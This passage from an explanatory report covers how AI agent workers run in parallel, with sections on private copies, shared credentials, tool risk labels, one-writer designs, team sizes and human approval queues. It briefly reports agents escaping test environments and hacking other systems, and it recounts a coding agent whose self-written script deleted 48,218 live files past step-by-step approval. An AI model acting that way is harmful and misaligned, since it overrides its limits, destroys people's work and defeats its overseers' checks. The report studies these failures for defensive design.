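Private copies can also save time on a single attempt. While a worker waits for a slow tool or model, software can guess the result and start the next step early, much as a processor guesses which branch a program will take. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) use a fast model to make the guess. If the guess is wrong, the software discards the early step and continues as usual.

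Let p be the chance that the guess leads to the right next step. If every step takes the same time and guessing takes none, the share of time saved over a long job approaches

p / (1 + p)

Even perfect guesses can save only half the time, because this version of the method looks one step ahead and so overlaps steps in pairs. At p = 0.55, the formula gives a saving of about 35%. Ye and colleagues found that up to 55% of guesses were right and that jobs took up to 20% less time. Making real guesses takes time, which probably explains part of the difference.

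Making several guesses at the next step raises the chance that one is right. If each guess has an independent 30% chance, three have a 66% chance of including the right one (1 − 0.7³). Only one next step is needed, so running all three early wastes at least two. This is harmless if the steps only look up an order, but if they issue refunds, at least two customers may get money by mistake.

Ye and colleagues therefore allow an early step only if it has no visible outside effects or software can reverse its effects. In their online-shopping test, for example, the software could check whether an item was eligible for return before the customer had finished explaining the problem. They also suggest repairing a wrong guess with a refund or replacement, which is less safe because it compensates for the mistake without undoing it.

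*AOSpec* (2026) is stricter. It runs early steps inside sandboxes such as DeltaBox, which can reverse changes to files and programs, and it starts a step early only if the sandbox can isolate the step's effects.

### Accounts and people outside the copy

Copying a machine also copies any passwords and access tokens stored on it. Twenty virtual machines with the same token can all use the same real bank account, even though none of them can see the others' files. The shop can avoid this by removing the tokens or by giving each copy a test account. But a test account may not behave like the real one, so the real bank may reject a payment that succeeded in its test system.

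People are harder to replace with private copies. If three workers are trying to find out which apology a shop's customer would accept, they can't each test one on a separate copy of her. A language model can play the customer, but its reply is only a guess at hers. If the workers all try their apologies on the real customer, she gets three, and her answer to the second may depend on the first. At most, the shop can let the workers rehearse privately and then send her one message.

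### When the original keeps changing

A copy also becomes outdated if other people keep changing the original. BranchFS prevents this by making the original read-only, but a shop can't stop taking orders while its AI workers compare solutions. Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the part of a remote service that its worker uses.

Suppose other people change something the job depends on once every 30 minutes on average, at random times. The chance that nothing relevant changes during a job lasting t minutes is

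e^(−t/30)

For a 15-minute job, about the average for one of the desktop attempts, the winning copy has a 39% chance of being out of date by the time the selector picks it. Making more attempts can increase this chance, because the selector may have to wait for the slowest one. The software therefore has to check for stale reads before it accepts the winner.

### Boundaries that fail

Private copies protect the original only if workers stay inside them, and a worker can leave one by accident. In BranchFS, a shortcut inside a branch may point to a file outside it, and a worker that follows the shortcut reaches the original. CUA-Sandbox has a similar weakness if its list of changeable resources is incomplete.

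Boundaries have also failed on a larger scale. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. If a worker gets out, deleting its copy does not undo its effects on other systems.

More workers mean more chances that one will affect something outside its private copy. Selecting one result doesn't reduce this risk, because a losing worker may already have had outside effects. Deleting its copy may destroy the evidence if the only record of its actions is inside. The software should therefore keep records of tool calls and network traffic where the workers can't change them, and someone should check the losing attempts for outside effects before deleting their copies.

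## How tools, tasks and approvals are handed to many workers

What a worker can do outside its private copy depends mostly on what the orchestrator gives it at the start: instructions, context, tools, and the credentials those tools need to access accounts. The instructions and context influence what the worker tries to do, but its tools and credentials limit which attempts can succeed.

### Instructions and context

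Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a research feature for Claude in which a lead model plans a search and starts workers to carry out parts of it. At first the lead model gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that each worker needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

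Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic added rules to the lead model's instructions: one worker for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Duplicated searches mostly waste money, but if two refund workers both treat the same customer as theirs, they may pay that customer twice.

Coding workers get more exact instructions in CAID, Geng and Neubig's system. A manager model first works out which parts of a program depend on which others. It then sends each worker a structured list of the files and functions to write, and holds back any task until its prerequisites are finished and merged.

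### One credential for twenty workers

Suppose twenty workers each handle a different customer's refund. The easiest arrangement is to give every worker a copy of the shop's access token. Each worker can then reach every customer's account, which allows 400 combinations of worker and account when the job needs only 20. In general, sharing the token among N workers serving N customers allows N² combinations when only N are needed.

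The extra access increases the risk to each customer. Suppose each worker has an independent 1% chance of harming every account it can reach. With the shared token, a customer is unharmed only if none of the twenty workers causes harm, so the chance of harm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If each worker's token opens only its own customer's account, the chance is 1%. Security engineers call the second arrangement *least privilege*.

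Separate tokens also help after something goes wrong. The shop can cancel one worker's token without stopping the other nineteen, and the payment company's log can show which worker made each request.

Least privilege doesn't prevent mistakes within a worker's own task. A refund worker must be able to pay its customer, so it can still pay the wrong amount. Some services also offer only broad tokens, in which case the shop can keep the token in an ordinary program that receives refund requests from the workers, checks the customer and amount, and makes the payment.

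Developers can also limit the tools, though the settings are easy to misread. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a toolkit for building Claude Code's loop into other software. The toolkit's list of "allowed" tools approves those tools in advance, but Claude can still request others. To block a tool, the developer must put it on a separate list. In the default mode, a request for a tool on neither list goes to the developer's approval function, and the toolkit refuses the request if there isn't one.

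### Labels on tools

Before deciding which tools need approval, a developer has to know what they do. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Since March 2025 it has let a tool's author attach four labels, which Model Context Protocol (2026) calls a "basic risk vocabulary":

| Label | Meaning | Assumed if missing | A tool that sends email |
|---|---|---|---|
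| Read-only | It doesn't modify its surroundings | No | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | Yes | No |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | No |
| Open-world | It deals with people or systems outside a closed setting | Yes | Yes |

Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a tool with no labels counts as risky on all four. He describes how OpenAI's Codex uses the labels to decide when to ask for approval. A read-only tool may run without it, while for other tools Codex then checks whether they are destructive.

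None of the four labels covers whether anyone can undo an action, as the table's last column shows for the refund job. An email adds a message to an inbox and destroys nothing, so a developer can truthfully label the email tool as not destructive. Yet nobody can unsend the email, and Atomix puts it in its most serious class. A shop that required approval only for destructive tools would send all twenty refund emails without approval. It would do better to require approval for any tool that is open-world and not read-only.

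The labels are also only hints. The tool's author writes them, and may mislabel a tool by mistake or to avoid the need for approval. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the labels match what the tool does, so the standard requires software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even an accurate label describes the tool as a whole, but a command-line tool may list files in one call and delete them in the next.

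Permissions still work when a tool has the wrong label. If the shop gives a worker a read-only database account, the database will reject any change the worker tries to make.

### Which tool calls wait

Labels can also determine which calls run at the same time. When Claude requests several calls in one turn, Anthropic's toolkit can run the read-only ones together, such as searching and reading files. It runs file edits and commands one after another to avoid conflicts. A developer's own tools also run one at a time unless the developer labels them read-only. A tool wrongly labeled read-only may therefore run without approval and at the same time as other calls.

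The Strands Agents toolkit runs all the tool calls in a turn concurrently by default. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, warns developers about concurrently running tools that change shared state, write to the same files, or have outside effects that depend on order.

The rules in Anthropic's toolkit and Strands cover the calls a model makes in a single turn, not the order in which separate workers act. Two Claude workers may each make their edits one at a time and still overwrite each other's changes. Preventing stale reads and lost updates between workers requires another mechanism, such as locks or separate copies.

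### Many readers and one writer

Many developers avoid these conflicts by having several workers read while only one writes. In Anthropic's research system, the lead model typically starts three to five workers, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead model starts more research if needed and combines the results. Running the workers in parallel and letting each make several searches at once cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

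A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 workers, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team succeeded by dividing the companies among its workers, while the single model searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Much of this gain probably came from using more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both parallel reading and greater token use. Anthropic also thought most coding was a poor fit for such teams at the time, because fewer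 of its parts could run in parallel and models weren't yet good at coordinating.

A day earlier, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had argued against parallel writing in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). He imagines two workers building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One is assigned the background but makes one that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Sharing the full history of the job could prevent these misunderstandings, but the bird and background might still have different visual styles because neither worker can see what the other is choosing.

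Yan argued more broadly that actions involve unstated decisions, and that workers acting in parallel will make conflicting ones. He recommended using a single worker that does everything in sequence, with another model to condense the worker's history when it gets too long.

The Flappy Bird example is invented, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Like the mismatched invoice fields, the problem can arise with or without tools, but such conflicts are easier to resolve when the parallel workers only read. The lead model can compare two searchers' conflicting findings before anything changes, but if two workers have already edited a live website, someone has to repair it.

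By April 2026 Cognition was using several agents together but had kept most of the restriction. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that such systems work best when "writes stay single-threaded" and the other agents contribute advice. In one arrangement, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe.

The reviewer works best when it hasn't seen the coding agent's context, because it is then freer to question that agent's decisions. Yan adds that models reason better when their context is shorter. The earlier advice to share everything still applies to a second writer, which has to know the first writer's decisions to match them.

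Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on jobs such as a feature that needs ten pull requests. This took more work than the company expected. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and assumed their workers could see what they saw. Workers didn't share discoveries with each other by default.

Anthropic's later *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives similar advice. In Claude Code, the main agent edits files and runs commands itself, while background workers search the code or look into separate questions. Anthropic recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. For long jobs that divide cleanly, such as moving each of a company's services to a new framework, it suggests teams of workers that all edit files, but warns that two of them may edit the same file. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that some customers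 spent months on elaborate teams, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well.

A team can also apply the one-writer rule at the merge. Each worker edits its own copy, and a single program or person decides what enters the shared version. CAID works roughly this way, as does Claude Code's "/batch" command, in which each worker submits a pull request.

### Two, four and eight coding workers

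Even with one gatekeeper, a team can have too many workers making changes. Geng and Neubig ran CAID with two, four and eight workers. On Commit0-Lite, the benchmark of software libraries, the score rose from two workers to four and fell at eight. On PaperBench, where workers reproduce research papers, using more than two workers increased the time and cost but improved the score only a little.

In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simpy, a simulation library, one worker's code passed 77.9% of the tests, four workers' code passed 92.1%, and eight workers' code passed 44.3%. The manager gave each of the four workers different files, but with eight it assigned several workers different functions in the same file, "events.py", so their separate versions of that file had to be reconciled at the merge.

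Under its instructions, the manager had to divide the work by file first, but it could split a file between workers by function if many functions were missing. A simple program could reject any plan that gives two workers the same file, although some of the eight workers might then have nothing to do.

Simpy is only one library, and CAID's results vary from run to run. On another library, minitorch, one run passed 8.7% of the tests and another passed 34.3%. In the weaker run, the manager never assigned a file that many of the tests depended on. Some of the drop on simpy could therefore be due to chance, but the lower average with eight workers suggests that not all of it was.

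*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) covers a wider range of team sizes, with teams of 1 to 32 agents building eight kinds of web application. Teams of around eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent.

Teams of eight had the lowest average token use per agent in Wu and colleagues' comparison, but total use kept rising as teams grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and each of eight used 40,000, the average would fall by more than half while the total more than tripled. The comparison also didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it doesn't show that eight agents built better ones or that eight is the ideal team size. Eight agents were too many in CAID, which is a good reason not to treat either result as a general rule.

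Wu and colleagues give a simple reason why large teams are hard to coordinate. If any two of n agents may need to communicate, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. Sending all messages through a coordinator reduces this to roughly one link per agent, but the coordinator then has to handle every message.

### Approval as a queue

A person who approves workers' actions has the same problem as that coordinator. If N workers each make r requests an hour, someone has to make N × r decisions an hour.

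Suppose each of twenty refund workers asks for approval every ten minutes. That makes 120 requests an hour. If a careful decision takes 45 seconds, one reviewer can handle 80 requests an hour, enough for about 13 workers.

Workers that wait for an answer stop making new requests, so the queue doesn't grow without limit. Instead, the work slows down to the reviewer's pace:

| Workers | Decisions needed per hour at full speed | Decisions one reviewer can make | Share of each worker's time spent waiting |
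|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 80 | Small |
| 20 | 120 | 80 | About 33% |
| 100 | 600 | 80 | About 87% |

Going from 20 workers to 100 doesn't increase output, because the reviewer still makes only 80 decisions an hour. To keep all 100 busy, the shop would need eight reviewers, or one who makes each decision in six seconds.

Twenty workers at full speed produce 960 requests in an eight-hour day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer has to catch about one a day, after approving hundreds of harmless ones that may make six seconds feel like enough.

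Refusing a tool call can add to the approval queue. Claude typically responds by trying a different approach, which may also need approval, or by reporting that it couldn't continue. The other workers don't learn of the refusal unless the orchestrator passes it on, so if twenty workers attempt the same call, someone may have to refuse it twenty times.

Another model can review some of the work, but that also takes time. In an early test of CAID on eight libraries, the average score rose from 55.1% when workers checked their own code to 60.2% when the manager reviewed every round, but the work took about 64% longer. A reviewing model also needs specific criteria. Anthropic warns that one told only to check whether an output is good will approve whatever it receives.

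Many people deal with the volume of approval requests by turning them off. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, experienced Claude Code users let it act without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions. This figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't show how often people approve individual requests. These users also interrupted Claude more often than new users did. This suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which works only if there is time to step in.

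### Deleting 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The details come only from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer available.

The developer had asked for repairs to software that analyzed historical stock-options data. One of the jobs was to rebuild a testing environment that contained Windows *junctions*, links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so it followed them and deleted live files. The deletion also damaged the project's git records so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history.

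According to the French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent deleted the files with a cleanup script it had written itself. Because a script runs as a single command, someone approving each command would have seen one request to clean up a test folder, not 48,218 requests to delete files. To refuse it, they would have had to notice how the script handled junctions.

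Watching would have helped only a little, because the script deleted about 470 files a second. A person who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost some 4,700 files. The odds get worse with more workers. Someone who checks twenty workers in rotation, at 15 seconds each, returns to each one every five minutes. A check has only about a one-in-three chance of falling within a given 103-second stretch, and even if it did, on average half the files would already be gone.

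This case, like the PocketOS deletion, involved a single agent, so it is evidence about speed but not about conflicts between workers. A backup on another machine would have protected the project better than a faster reviewer.

### Approving whole plans or only irreversible steps

One way to give reviewers more time for each decision is to ask them only about irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job with 4,000 tool calls would need 32 decisions instead of 4,000. At 45 seconds each, the reviewer would spend 24 minutes instead of 50 hours.

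The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. The cleanup script might well have passed as a routine, reversible step, since the agent was supposed to be rebuilding a test environment. The rule is safer if the remaining actions happen in a private copy, or if the software takes a backup first, so that a sorting mistake can be undone. A reviewer who is asked about irreversible actions one at a time also doesn't see their combined effect.

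The other way is to approve a whole plan before the workers start. The shop owner could approve one list of twenty customers, with the amount and the email for each. The list would show the $800 total, which twenty separate $40 requests would not. Claude's toolkit supports the first half of this process with a planning mode, in which Claude explores and proposes changes without editing the source files.

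Software has to hold the workers to the approved plan. If the owner approves a $40 refund for a particular customer, the payment program can reject a $60 refund or a second $40 refund. A plan that exists only as instructions to the workers can't block either one.

Plans work less well when workers discover what they need to do along the way. A repair worker may not know which services are faulty until it has listed them, so a plan written beforehand must be vague or incomplete. In the 48,000-file case, a reviewer could reasonably have approved the plan "Rebuild the testing environment". For such jobs, workers can first investigate with read-only access, then submit an exact list of changes. Approval takes time, so the software should check that list for stale reads just before carrying it out.
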